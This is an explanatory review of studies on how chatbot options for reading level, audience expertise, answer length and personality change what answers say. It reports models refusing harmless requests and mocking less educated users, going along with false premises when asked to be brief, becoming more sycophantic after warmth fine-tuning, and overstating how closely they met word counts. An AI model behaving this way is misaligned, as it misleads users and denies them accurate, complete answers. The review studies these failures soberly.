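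Passages at the two easiest levels were about two to three grades too easy. At level 3 they were about six grades too hard, and at levels 4 and 5 they were roughly nine to twelve grades too hard. A user moving such a control from 2 to 3 would therefore get a much bigger jump in difficulty than they would expect from one step. The formulas also stop giving meaningful grades at the top of the scale, where the average passage scored above grade 25, which is beyond any school level. With only 38 passages per model, the exact figures are uncertain, but all three models erred in the same directions.

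In early trials, Zhou and colleagues found that the models wrote too little, especially at easier reading levels. So in these newer models too, a request for easier text also produced shorter text. To compensate, the researchers asked for 40% more words than they wanted at level 1 and 30% more at level 2, and tried again when the length was wrong. With these adjustments, the passages were within about a tenth of the target length.

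Users can also set several properties at once, as in ChatGPT's characteristics menu. In *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026) tested whether a second setting interferes with the first. They asked models for text at five levels of one quality, such as humor, and had GPT-4.1 rank the results. A score of 1 means the ranking matched the requested order perfectly, and 0 means the two were unrelated. For humor in short stories, an 11-billion-parameter Llama model scored 0.81 when humor was the only setting and 0.36 when the prompt also specified a level of persuasiveness. Qwen3-14B's score barely changed, from 0.92 to 0.90.

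The problem varies a lot between models, and some handle two settings well. But Labroo and colleagues' scores depend only on the order of the results, so they don't show whether the steps between levels were even. A model could get a perfect 1 even if level 2 were barely funnier than level 1 and level 3 were much funnier than level 2.

*A Concise Agent is Less Expert* (Cho, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an actual preset option. The study gave GPT-5-mini, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3-8B the opening messages of 200 conversations, half of them task-oriented and half about daily life. The system prompt either named only a topic or added a request to be, for example, concise, friendly or expert. A language model then compared each styled reply with a neutral one and decided which showed more of a given quality. If a style had no effect on that quality, the styled reply should win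 about half the time.

Concise replies won only 25.6% of the comparisons on expertise. That is a large side effect, but another language model judged how expert the replies seemed, and it may have rated longer replies as more expert because of their length. The result doesn't show that the concise replies contained errors or left out anything important.

Some side effects also depended on which of two qualities the prompt requested. Replies prompted to be expert seemed more efficient than neutral ones in 66% of comparisons, but replies prompted to be efficient seemed more expert than neutral ones in only 34.6%. Knowing that two qualities are related is therefore not enough to predict what an option will do, so testers have to try each option separately.

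Cho and colleagues found that the strength of the side effects differed between chatbots. GPT-5-mini showed only weak side effects in task-oriented conversations, while Qwen3-8B showed strong ones both there and in conversations about daily life. The researchers did not test the largest models, and they looked only at the first reply in each conversation. They warn that their design may overestimate the side effects people would encounter in longer chats.

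## What changes when a user selects an expertise or audience level?

An audience level describes a reader, and a model can adapt its answer to that reader by replacing technical terms, leaving out facts, adding explanations, or choosing different examples and advice. In tests, models tend to make several of these changes at once, and not always in the direction the level suggests.

### Five versions of the same answer

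People who tried the complexity slider built by Panigrahi and August had trouble telling some neighboring levels apart. The researchers then tested whether models can write at five distinct levels. They used 98 questions written by experts in biology, biophysics, physics, photonics and computer science, each with an expert's report answering it. They asked the model to rewrite each report for the slider's five audiences, from a college student to a senior researcher, using only information from the question and the report.

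Panigrahi and August tested GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, running Claude both with and without extended reasoning ("thinking"). They scored every version on three measures:

- Jargon is the percentage of words that are not on a list of 3,000 familiar English words.
- Information is the number of separate facts, as counted by another model, GPT-4.1.
- Length is the number of characters.

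All three measures should rise with each level. The table shows, for each measure, the percentage of questions for which it rose at all four steps.

| Model | Jargon | Information | Length | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5% | 32% | 98% | 3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 13% | 14% | 77% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33% | 43% | 100% | 14% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking | 46% | 33% | 87% | 17% |
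| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 18% | 24% | 99% | 6% |

The models wrote more for more expert readers, but they were much less consistent about using harder words or including more facts.

Moving from college student to junior PhD student raised jargon most reliably, for 88 to 100% of questions. Later steps were less reliable. When the level changed from postdoctoral to senior researcher, jargon in GPT-5.1's answers rose for only 28% of questions and usually fell. In one answer, "high-titer expression in suitable production platforms" became "platform selection" at the next level up.

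A second run with 459 other questions gave similar results. Changing the labels to child, teen, college student, graduate student and expert helped more. Jargon then rose at every step for 18 to 80% of questions, and all three measures rose at every step for 11 to 34%. A menu with widely spaced levels will therefore probably work better than one with fine gradations. However, the questions were a poor fit for the new labels, because they covered topics that few children ask about, such as optomechanical cooling.

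### How to read these percentages

With the child-to-expert labels, GPT-5.1 gave more information at every step for 51% of questions. The paper mistakenly calls this "close to chance level". Chance would be 50% for a single step but less than 1% for every step, because five different amounts can be ordered in 120 ways and only one of those orders rises throughout.

The standard is also strict, since a model that got each step right 80% of the time, independently, would get all four right for only 41% of questions. The low figures in the table therefore show that the levels are unreliable, but not that they are random. However, GPT-5.1's 28% on the last step is worse than the 50% expected from a coin toss.

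Part of that fall may come from how the test measures jargon. The score is a percentage, so a version can contain more technical terms than the previous one and still score lower if it also contains many more ordinary words. GPT-5.1's answers got longer at the last step for 98% of questions, so this could easily have happened. The test also ignores the size of a change, so one extra fact counts as much as twenty.

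In other ways the test may have been easier than real use. The model wrote all five versions in response to one prompt, so it could make each version harder than the one before. Most products ask the model for one answer at one level, so it has no other version to compare. Panigrahi and August also tried separate prompts but chose the single one. They supplied the facts too, whereas a chatbot answering a new question has to choose them.

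### Do readers recognize the intended level?

More jargon or length matters little if readers can't tell whom an answer is for. In *ELI-Why*, Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested whether readers can tell, using explanations GPT-4 wrote for questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" The prompt asked for a version suited to someone with an elementary school, high school or graduate education. People read explanations for 400 questions, without knowing the intended level, and judged which level each one suited.

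Raters identified the intended level of GPT-4's explanations about 50% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. They thought most of the explanations were for high school readers. For comparison, the researchers collected explanations from the web for 40 of the questions, and raters identified the intended level of 79% of those. That comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4, because the graduate-level web texts came from research papers and journals and the elementary ones from a Reddit forum called Explain Like I'm Five, and both kinds are easy to recognize.

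On a readability scale where higher scores mean easier text, GPT-4's explanations averaged 54 for elementary school, 46 for high school and 35 for graduate school. But scores varied so much within each level that the three groups overlapped, mostly in the range between high school and college. The question also seemed to affect how simple the explanation was. Explanations that raters found far too simple tended to answer questions like those on a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers.

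Joshi and colleagues also asked adults with different educational backgrounds whether an explanation taught them something new that connected to what they already knew. Physics graduates fared worst, finding the graduate-level explanation informative in this sense for only 19% of questions. GPT-4 is long out of date, so these exact figures are weak evidence about current chatbots. But the newer models in Panigrahi and August's test also had the most trouble at the advanced end.

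### Why a simpler answer can be longer

A simpler answer can be longer because the writer explains difficult ideas instead of cutting them, which is called elaborative simplification. Srikanth and Li (2020), in *Elaborative Simplification*, studied news articles that professional editors had rewritten for younger readers. One article said that some Egyptian mummies still have arteries, and that scientists can sometimes tell whether these had hardened. The editors' version adds that an artery is a tube that moves blood through the body, and that the artery could show whether the person had been healthy.

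The researchers searched 1,042 articles and found 1,299 added sentences like these, though they probably missed many. Some were definitions that would fit any article on the subject, while others drew conclusions from the story itself. For example, in an article about a girl who attends two schools each year, the editors added that switching between schools makes it harder to learn.

A beginner level may therefore lengthen an answer for a good reason. A ten-year-old needs an extra sentence to explain "artery" that a doctor does not. The additions can also introduce new claims, as with the girl's two schools, and a chatbot's reader gets these without the check an editor could make before publication.

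In the tests so far, models have usually written less for beginners than for experts. In Joshi and colleagues' study, GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences for elementary school, 7.1 for high school, 8.5 for graduate school and 5.1 when the prompt named no level. Asking for a high-school explanation therefore added about two sentences, which few users would expect from a level that sounds fairly basic.

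Explanations can also end up at the wrong level. In one example from Panigrahi and August, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used the term "meta-reason" for a senior PhD student but explained the idea in simple words for a postdoctoral researcher. The postdoctoral version was longer but had less jargon and fewer facts, so length is a poor guide to whether an audience level has worked.

### Which facts and advice change

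Counting facts doesn't show which ones are missing. The best evidence on that comes from medicine, where researchers have asked models the same question on behalf of different people. These studies describe the person in the message instead of selecting an audience level from a menu. An audience level gives the model some of the same information, so it could well have similar effects, but a user's description of themselves also contains other clues, such as a personal stake in the answer.

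Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, wrote each of 19 mental health cases from three perspectives: a clinician describing a patient, a caregiver describing a loved one, and a person describing themselves. They collected 35,055 answers from 41 models. Advice to see a professional appeared in 95% of answers when the writer was a caregiver or patient, and in 66% when the writer was a clinician. The lower rate makes sense for clinicians, who are professionals themselves, but it would make less sense for a patient who picked an expert level just to get precise wording.

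The answers differed most in what the models mentioned without being asked. Lisdexamfetamine is the only drug the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for binge-eating disorder. The table shows how often the models recommended it for that condition.

| Who asked | "What would you recommend?" | "Are there any medications you would recommend?" |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 92% | 91% |
| Caregiver | 36% | 83% |
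| Patient | 18% | 79% |

Patients could get almost the same information as clinicians, but only if they knew to ask about medication. Twenty of the models never recommended the drug to a patient who asked the general question. Yet when Flathers and colleagues had those same models rate treatments from −3 to +3, the drug averaged 2.2 for patients and 2.0 for clinicians. These ratings make it hard to attribute the gap to the drug being less suitable for patients.

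Answers to clinicians also included a dose more often, in 70 of 240 mentions of the drug, compared with 4 of 265 in answers to patients and caregivers. Answers to patients and caregivers usually mentioned a prescriber instead, and they used more brand names.

Some of the difference may come from whether the message named the diagnosis rather than from who was asking. The clinician's message named it in all 17 cases that involved a condition, while the patient's message named it in only seven and described symptoms in the rest.

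### Experts can lose the basics

An expert does not necessarily get everything a beginner gets, plus more. Yousefi, Aiersilan and colleagues (2026) found this in *Same Question, Different Answers* when they asked six models for help with quitting smoking. Each question began with a short self-description, such as a 40-year-old office manager with no medical background or a 40-year-old lung specialist who smokes in secret. The researchers' software checked each answer for seven basic topics, including nicotine replacement, prescription drugs, withdrawal symptoms and telephone quit lines.

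Five of the six models gave self-described experts fewer of these facts than they gave novices. The gap was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which averaged 4.17 facts for novices and 2.74 for experts. One of its answers to the lung specialist covered only two of the seven facts and discussed the shame that healthcare providers who smoke often feel. The sixth model, GPT-5.5, gave experts slightly more facts than novices.

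Some of these omissions could be good judgment, since an expert may not need the basics. But a lung specialist can know about a drug without having considered taking it. Someone who picks an expert level to get more depth would also be surprised to get less of the standard advice. Yousefi and colleagues caution that their experts and novices also differed in occupation and smoking history, and that people would need to read the answers to confirm the keyword search results.

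All six models were more likely to refer novices than experts to a doctor or another authority. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 69% of answers to novices and 26% of answers to experts.

Age mattered even more for medication. GPT-5.5 named prescription drugs in 22% of its answers to 16-year-olds and 88% of its answers to 40-year-olds. Part of this gap may be appropriate, because regulators have not approved these drugs for minors, but a model can still name a drug and explain why it isn't the usual choice at 16. If a "teen" option works the same way, an adult who picks it for the plain language could miss treatments suitable for adults.

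Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, found that people who sound less knowledgeable can also receive less information. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in more and less technical language, in English and Chinese, and put them to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Answers to the less technical versions consistently left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps. The more technical questions also gave clearer context, which may account for some of the difference.

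These results seem to conflict with the smoking study because the two teams looked for different things. Yousefi and colleagues counted basic facts, which a model might skip for someone who appears to know them. Xu and colleagues looked for mechanisms, thresholds, timelines and risks, details that simplifying tends to remove. Selecting an audience level could therefore remove detail from a beginner's answer and basic facts from an expert's.

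### Caveats and examples

*InfoLossQA* (2024) distinguishes between two ways simplified text can lose information, which are omitting it and making it vague. Suppose a trial found that a drug lowered blood pressure in adults under 60 over eight weeks. "The drug lowered blood pressure in some adults for a while" makes the age group and duration vague. "The drug lowers blood pressure" omits both, which turns a result about one group into a claim about everyone.

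*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than the originals did, even when the prompt asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73% of cases. The study shows that caveats are easily lost when a model condenses research, but it didn't compare audience levels, so it can't show whether asking for a beginner's version makes the problem worse.

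Examples and the style of explanation also change with the reader. When GPT-4 wrote for elementary school readers, it often added scenes such as "playing in the park", and Joshi and colleagues had to tell it to leave out ornamental words. They also found that explanations for more educated readers more often described how something happens and less often what it is for. For example, plants shed pollen because the tips of the anthers dry out (how it happens), and they shed it to reproduce (what it is for). The share of GPT-4's explanations that described how something happens rose from 55% at the elementary level to 64% at the graduate level.

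Adapting an answer to its reader can still be worth the risk. In *ReLay*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) had 50 people without medical training read three standard summaries of medical research, written by experts, and three that a model tailored to each reader after the reader had put questions to a chatbot. People understood the tailored summaries better and rated them more highly, though asking questions first may have helped. In separate tests with five models, Chan and colleagues found that tailoring can also increase the risk of inventing claims and reinforcing readers' false beliefs.

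### Accuracy and refusals

A simpler answer should still be correct. In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2026) tested whether models make more mistakes for people who seem less educated. They gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B, all from 2024 or earlier, multiple-choice questions preceded by a short first-person biography.

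In one test, models answered science questions accompanied by user biographies, which came in pairs that differed only in education. Claude answered 95.6% of the questions correctly with no biography, 91.7% for a less educated American and 69.3% for a less educated Iranian. It scored 94.8% for an educated Iranian, so neither nationality nor education alone explains the biggest drop. GPT-4 showed no significant difference in this test. Llama 3 did worse with every biography than with none, and it did better for the less educated American than for the educated one. For Llama 3, including a biography seems to have mattered more than the education it described.

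Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of the time when the biography described a less educated person who was not a native English speaker, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged many of these refusals condescending, and in some, Claude mocked the person's way of speaking. The researchers had created several of the biographies by asking GPT-4 to describe someone "very uneducated", a prompt likely to produce caricatures. A menu option labeled "high school" is a much milder signal than such a biography.

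Newer evidence is more reassuring, although none of it repeats this experiment. The five models that Xu and colleagues tested almost never refused, and two medically trained reviewers found no loss of accuracy in a sample of 230 answers. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) examined refusals of harmless requests when the prompt assigned a persona, such as a member of a particular religious group. The persona affected refusals, but the choice of model affected them more. Newer model families mostly refused less than older ones, but refusals increased in Google's Gemma models. For current chatbots, there is therefore better evidence of missing information than of wrong answers or refusals.

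### Answers below the user's level

An accurate answer can still be too basic for its reader. Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaking the Right Language*, looked for such mismatches in 25,033 real conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot from June 2024. They had GPT-4 Turbo label the expertise of both the user and the chatbot in each conversation on a five-point scale from novice to expert. Another automated method estimated how satisfied the user was.

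GPT-4 Turbo labeled 64% of users as novices and rated the chatbot as proficient or expert in 77% of conversations. Satisfaction tended to be higher when the chatbot was proficient or expert, whatever the user's level. It fell when the chatbot's level was below the user's, and the average score was negative with a gap of just one level. The gap mattered mainly in complex tasks, such as analyzing or creating something, and hardly at all in simple ones, such as looking up a fact.

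These results suggest that setting an audience level too low does more harm than setting it too high, but Palta and colleagues stress that the results are correlational. A vague or mistaken answer would probably look inexpert and annoy the user, even if its difficulty suited them. The study also relies on GPT-4's labels, which can still be wrong. The researchers checked these labels against human judgments, but they did not ask the users how satisfied they were.

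Novices' estimated satisfaction was higher with expert answers, but they wrote more when the answers were simpler. Users at every level wrote more when the chatbot's expertise was close to their own. Writing more could mean that they were interested, or that they needed more attempts to get what they wanted. These users also hadn't chosen a level from a menu. Someone who picks a beginner level has asked for simpler answers and may be happier to get them.

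## What changes when a user selects a shorter or longer answer?

Choosing an audience level often changes an answer's length as a side effect. Users can also change the length directly by selecting an option such as Claude Code's Concise or by typing a request in the chat. A shorter answer has to leave something out, and whether it is still good depends on what the model cuts.

### Three things a model can cut

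A model can shorten an answer by cutting repetition or supporting detail, but it can also cut the reasoning or correction that makes the answer right. For example, a user might ask which year Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity. The question has a false premise, because the Nobel committee singled out his work on the photoelectric effect instead. The table shows an invented example of an answer to this question getting shorter with each cut.

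| Version | Answer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | It was the 1921 prize, but not for relativity. The committee singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of metal. So relativity was not the reason he won. | 36 |
| Without the repetition | It was the 1921 prize, but not for relativity. The committee singled out his law of the photoelectric effect, which describes how light knocks electrons out of metal. | 28 |
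| Also without the supporting detail | It was the 1921 prize, but not for relativity. | 9 |
| Also without the correction | It was the 1921 prize. | 5 |

The shortest answer gives the right year but doesn't correct the user's belief that the prize was for relativity. Keeping the correction would have added only four words, so a short answer doesn't have to mislead. Someone who asks for a shorter answer presumably expects to lose the repetition and perhaps some detail, but not the correction.

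### What "answer briefly" removes

*Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (Poddar, Koley and colleagues, 2025) examines what chatbots' answers contain. The researchers gave 12 models questions from five collections, most of them factual, and two of the researchers sorted the text of 500 answers into six categories. The core answer made up about 42% of the text, extra helpful information 21%, irrelevant text 18%, explanations 11.5% and pleasantries 5%.

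That leaves only about 2% for repetition, so cutting repetition alone would barely have shortened these answers. The figure is rough because the two researchers disagreed about repetition more than any other category. The models were small or are now old, and much of the irrelevant text came from two model families, so current chatbots probably have less padding to cut.

Poddar and colleagues found that adding "Answer briefly" to the question shortened answers by about 38% on average, and asking for only the minimal answer shortened them by about 60%. The shorter answers usually matched the reference answers better, but the researchers measured this by counting overlapping words. A model scores well on that measure if it leaves out everything missing from a short reference answer, including information a user might have wanted.

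The researchers' examples from Google's Gemma-2-9B include both good and bad cuts. Asked to convert 29 centimeters to meters, the model normally explained the method. With "Answer briefly" added, it gave only "0.29 m", and few people would miss the rest. But when asked to leave out pleasantries, it sometimes left out explanations and extra information too.

The advice could change as well. The model was asked how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television. It recommended Apple's AirPlay when told to give only the minimal answer, but when told to answer briefly, it began with turning on Miracast, a rival system that iPhones don't support. Both prompts asked for a short answer, but only the first produced a sensible first step. One example can't show how often this happens.

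Stopping the model early would not solve the problem. About 19% of the answers did not begin with the core answer, usually because the model opened with pleasantries, so a strict token limit could cut off the core answer.

### Short answers to misleading questions

The best-known evidence that brevity can harm accuracy comes from *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers work for Giskard, which sells AI testing and so has a commercial interest in finding problems. Giskard has published the code and some of the questions so others can check the results, and its funders include Google DeepMind and the European Union.

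The test used 876 questions in English, French and Spanish, based on satirical articles and similar material. Some, such as a question about the name of the first canine president of the United States, had an absurd premise. Others were reasonable questions to which a satirical source had given a false answer. A model passed if it did not present the false information as fact, so it could pass by saying it knew of no such event.

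Le Jeune and colleagues tested 17 models with two groups of prompts. The neutral prompts just asked the model to answer questions, or added nothing. The concise prompts asked for an answer using phrases such as "in a few words" or "briefly". Each group had four wordings, so that one odd phrase wouldn't determine the result.

Instructions to answer concisely significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. These included GPT-4o, Mistral Large and all three Claude models tested. The other six, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, showed no significant change.

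Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. Such judges tend to favor longer answers, which could have made the concise answers look worse than they were. To check, the researchers reviewed 50 judgments of answers written under concise prompts and 50 under neutral prompts, and found three mistakes in each group. A sample of this size could miss a small bias, but a small bias would not explain a 20% drop.

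The test is narrower than its result might suggest. Questions about canine presidents are not typical of what people ask chatbots, and Le Jeune and colleagues did not report the same comparison for ordinary factual questions. They also left out models that reason before answering.

### Is the problem a lack of room?

Giskard's explanation is that a good rebuttal takes space. Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, argues that a model told to be brief must either give a short, inaccurate answer or seem unhelpful by rejecting the question. But long answers can also be wrong. In one of Giskard's examples, a model describes a nonexistent secret plan for Italian police to protect French institutions after an election, including its code name and the politicians who supposedly agreed to it.

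In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) provide a better test of this explanation. They wrote 300 requests that each contained a falsehood, such as a request to summarize Einstein's speech accepting the Nobel Prize for relativity. They then added different instructions and counted how often a model treated the falsehood as fact, without correcting it or expressing doubt.

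With no added instructions, the six models in this part of the study did so for 0 to 5% of requests. A word limit raised the rate by 8.9 percentage points on average, and a request for brevity by 2.2. The models differed widely. With a word limit, DeepSeek-V3.2's rate rose from 3.3% to 24.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's stayed at zero.

Chen and colleagues also varied the limit. The table shows the percentage of requests for which each model accepted the falsehood. Every prompt in this test also included a hint not to add extra commentary, which makes corrections less likely at any limit.

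| Word limit | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29.3% | 18.3% | 28.0% | 32.7% |
| 500 | 29.0% | 19.3% | 27.7% | 35.0% |
| 3,000 | 39.5% | 11.7% | 19.6% | 42.3% |
| None | 14.7% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 29.7% |

A 3,000-word limit helped GPT-5.1 and Grok, but Gemini and DeepSeek accepted more falsehoods with a 3,000-word limit than with a 50-word one. Lack of room doesn't seem to be the main problem, since a correction fits easily within either limit. Any stated limit may make the request look like a writing task to complete rather than a claim to check.

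These results are also the best indication of how newer models respond to requests for brevity. Phare's concise prompts affected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among other models, whereas a request for brevity raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate only from 0% to 0.3%. GPT-5.1's rose from 0.7% to 3.3%. The two studies used different questions and wording, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that a preset option that only asks for concise answers may now do less harm than Phare found, though an exact word limit seems riskier.

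### When shorter answers are more accurate

*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that brevity can make answers more accurate. Hakim first ran 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard tests of mathematics, science, common sense and reading comprehension. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of these problems, or 7.7%. Hakim suspected that the large models were making mistakes because they wrote too much.

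To test this, Hakim gave the 115 problems to three small models and four large ones with three prompts. The control prompt set no limit on length. The brief prompt asked for a solution in under 50 words for mathematics, one sentence of explanation for multiple-choice questions, and at most ten words for reading comprehension. The last prompt asked for only the final answer.

| Prompt | Small models correct | Large models correct |
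|---|---|---|
| Control | 84.4% | 40.2% |
| Brief | 81.3% | 66.5% |
| Final answer only | 69.5% | 61.7% |

The brief prompt raised the large models' accuracy by 26.3 percentage points and lowered the small models' by 3.1. The large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics problems and on one of the two sets of science problems, but the gap between them grew from 23.5 to 24.3 points on reading comprehension. Hakim thinks the extra text was useful there because the questions require a model to combine several sentences of a passage.

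The same instruction shortened the large models' answers by 60%, from a median of 197 tokens to 78, but the small models' answers by only 15%. Moving a user from one model to another could therefore change how much a chatbot's "concise" option shortens answers, even if the option's wording stays the same.

The accuracy gain is less certain than it looks in the table. Hakim picked problems on which large models did badly and small models did well, so almost any change to the prompt would probably help the large models and hurt the small ones. The four large models also had a bigger gap to close than large models in general, and Hakim calls the reduction in that gap an upper bound.

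Scoring may have contributed too. Software searched each answer for a letter or number in a recognizable form and marked the answer wrong if it found none. The brief prompt for multiple-choice questions included a request for a letter, but the control prompt did not. Answers also had a 512-token limit, which could have cut off a long solution before its conclusion. Hakim checked 200 random answers and found that the software had read 98.5% correctly, but the error rate could still have been higher for long answers to these particular problems.

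### How both findings can be true

Phare and Hakim's experiment measured different things. Hakim's problems are sound questions with one right answer, usually a letter or a number. A brief reply can contain everything the scoring software checks, and the text it leaves out might have included a mistake. In Phare, the right response is often to reject the question, in which case a reply that gives only the requested name or date fails.

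Hakim's scoring also ignores supporting detail, so a correct letter with no explanation gets full marks even though a student might learn nothing from it. Because Hakim tested the brief prompt only on the selected 7.7% of problems, the experiment doesn't show that brevity improves accuracy overall.

Both findings show that some of the text matters. When Hakim's prompt went from a brief explanation to none, accuracy fell for both groups of models. Someone who wants the solution to an equation may lose nothing with a concise setting, but someone who asks how much vitamin C will cure a cold needs the model to say that it doesn't cure colds. Giving only an amount would be worse than giving no answer.

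### Does hidden reasoning protect a short answer?

Many current models work through a problem before they answer, in text the user may not see, so a short visible answer can follow a lot of reasoning. Poddar and colleagues measured two small DeepSeek reasoning models and found that reasoning made up 53% to 74% of everything the models generated.

This should help with problems like Hakim's, because the model can still do the calculation when it displays only the result. It may help less with false premises. Berenstein (2025) reports in *Phare LLM benchmark V2* that reasoning models were better at debunking false claims that users stated outright, but had no statistical advantage when a question contained a subtle false premise or led them toward a wrong answer. The benchmark included GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, but Berenstein gives no separate results for concise prompts.

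Detecting a false claim helps the user only if the answer includes the correction. When Chen and colleagues measured the internal activity of Qwen3.5-9B, the model appeared to register falsehoods just as strongly when it went along with them as when it corrected them. Hidden reasoning could give a model more opportunity to notice a mistake, but a length instruction could still lead it to omit the correction from the visible answer. No result here isolates that effect by keeping the reasoning the same and shortening only the answer.

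### How closely models meet a word count

A user can ask for a specific number of words instead of a "shorter" answer, but models often miss the target. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that most models write too much when the target is short and too little when it is long. It also found that the word counts models reported for their own answers were closer to the target than the real counts were, so asking a chatbot whether it kept to 100 words is not a reliable check.

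*Can LLMs Track Their Output Length?* (2026) found that the errors in three small models' estimates of their own output length grew as the text got longer. Llama-3.1-8B estimated words more accurately than tokens and also followed word targets more closely than token targets, so poor counting may explain some of the missed targets.

Newer models can get fairly close to a requested length, but Zhou and colleagues needed adjusted targets and about two attempts per passage to get within about a tenth of the target length. A user who types a target length into a chat usually gets one attempt and no adjustment.

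Models still often exceed word limits when writing long documents. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) asked models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 to write military planning briefs of no more than 3,000 words. Of at least 480 briefs, only 285 stayed below the limit. The software truncated the rest before grading, so a poorly planned brief could lose its ending.

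### What a longer setting adds

By default, many models already write more than a question needs. On a set of questions from Google searches, GPT-4o mini's answers averaged 142 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 27. Poddar and colleagues found that the newer models they studied, such as GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1, added more explanations and extra information than older ones like GPT-3.5. A longer setting might add still more of this material, although the researchers did not test a prompt that asked for longer answers.

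Extra length can add things the reader needs in a demanding document. Experts wrote 1,257 requirements for the MA-Bench briefs, covering points to include and mistakes to avoid. With no length limit, longer briefs tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.70 between length and score. The correlation fell to 0.26 under the 3,000-word limit.

About 60% of the failures to meet a requirement in those planning briefs came from leaving the point out, and under 2% came from incorrect or unsupported content. However, the correlation between length and score doesn't prove that length caused the higher scores, because better models may simply write more. A planning brief also has to cover over a hundred separate requirements, compared with one for a question about converting centimeters.

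When a question has a short right answer, a longer response gives the model more chances to make a mistake. Hakim classified 100 wrong answers from large models and found that the most common type was long, mistaken reasoning. The extra words may also make readers more confident in an answer, even when they add nothing useful. It is less clear whether a longer setting adds hedging, because neither Poddar and colleagues' six categories nor the MA-Bench scores measure it separately.

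## Does selecting a tone or personality change the substance of an answer?

OpenAI's examples suggest that selecting a personality can change the substance of an answer. OpenAI shows how each of seven personalities answers a request for quick advice before a presentation. The Efficient personality's advice is to repeat one core message, and its answer is the only one without advice about breathing.

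Personality also changes which facts an answer includes. When asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT answers yes under every personality, but with different details. The Default answer includes the name of the fungus that leafcutter ants grow. The Professional answer covers the bacteria that ants use against weeds, and the Candid answer describes tiny workers that ride on leaves as guards. Only the Quirky answer mentions dinosaurs, and its claim that they were alive when ants were already farming is doubtful, because biologists date the origin of ant farming to about 66 million years ago, around when the dinosaurs died out.

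Selecting a different personality can change even the verdict. One sample user says that someone read their message an hour ago and asks, "Am I overthinking this?" The Friendly and Professional answers are both that the user probably is, while the Efficient answer is that "without more data you cannot conclude anything".

If a personality guides only how ChatGPT communicates, as OpenAI says, then communication must include choosing the facts, the advice and sometimes the conclusion.

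More specifically, OpenAI promises that choosing less warmth or enthusiasm in the characteristics menu will not change an answer's length or completeness. It illustrates the warmth setting with two sets of job interview tips, one for More and one for Less. Both are exactly 26 words long, but only the Less answer includes researching the company and confirming the logistics. The first ten words of the More answer are encouragement. At a fixed length, extra warmth has to replace other content. The two emoji examples, by contrast, give the same five tips.

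Sampling variation may explain some or all of the differences between the ant answers. OpenAI's coding examples give a rough idea of how large this variation can be. A personality isn't supposed to affect code, but the Default version of a space game has optional combat, while the Friendly version has typed commands and no mention of combat. If personality has no effect on code, those differences are sampling variation.

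### Changes that the label implies

Some changes of substance are part of what the user chose. For example, someone who selects Candid should expect to hear about risks, because an adviser who kept quiet about them would not be candid.

Other changes are mentioned in an option's description but not in its name. OpenAI says Friendly answers "surface trade-offs and likely outcomes" and help users reach their own decisions. A user who saw only the name would expect warmth, and might be puzzled to get pros and cons instead of a recommendation.

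The names and descriptions of the tone and personality options don't suggest that choosing one could change which facts an answer gives about ants or how it judges an unanswered message. Such a change can be harmless, since no short answer can include every fact about ants. It is a problem when the omitted information matters to the user's decision or when an added statement is false.

The prompt behind a persona can contain more than its name suggests. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (2026) prints the prompts that a company used in a field experiment on its chatbot platform. Besides tone and vocabulary, the warm and cool prompts both cover the chatbot's identity, how it interacts with users and how it handles conflict. The cool prompt forbids "unnecessary emotional processing" and tells the chatbot to give the solution before the explanation. A user who picked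 this persona for its calm voice would also get a different way of handling disagreements.

### Models trained to be warm

The best-known evidence that warmth can make answers less accurate comes from Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's answers to sound warmer while keeping their meaning and facts. They then trained five models (two sizes of Llama, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B and GPT-4o) on the rewritten conversations. This further training, called fine-tuning, changes a model's parameters.

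The warm models made more mistakes than the originals on all four of the main tests. Error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation such as conspiracy theories, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase across all the tests was 7.4 points, which is large given that the original models had error rates between 4% and 35%.

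The paper's abstract reports a larger increase, of 10 to 30 points. None of the four averages is that high, so the range presumably comes from particular models and conditions. The average of 7.4 points is a better guide to the typical effect.

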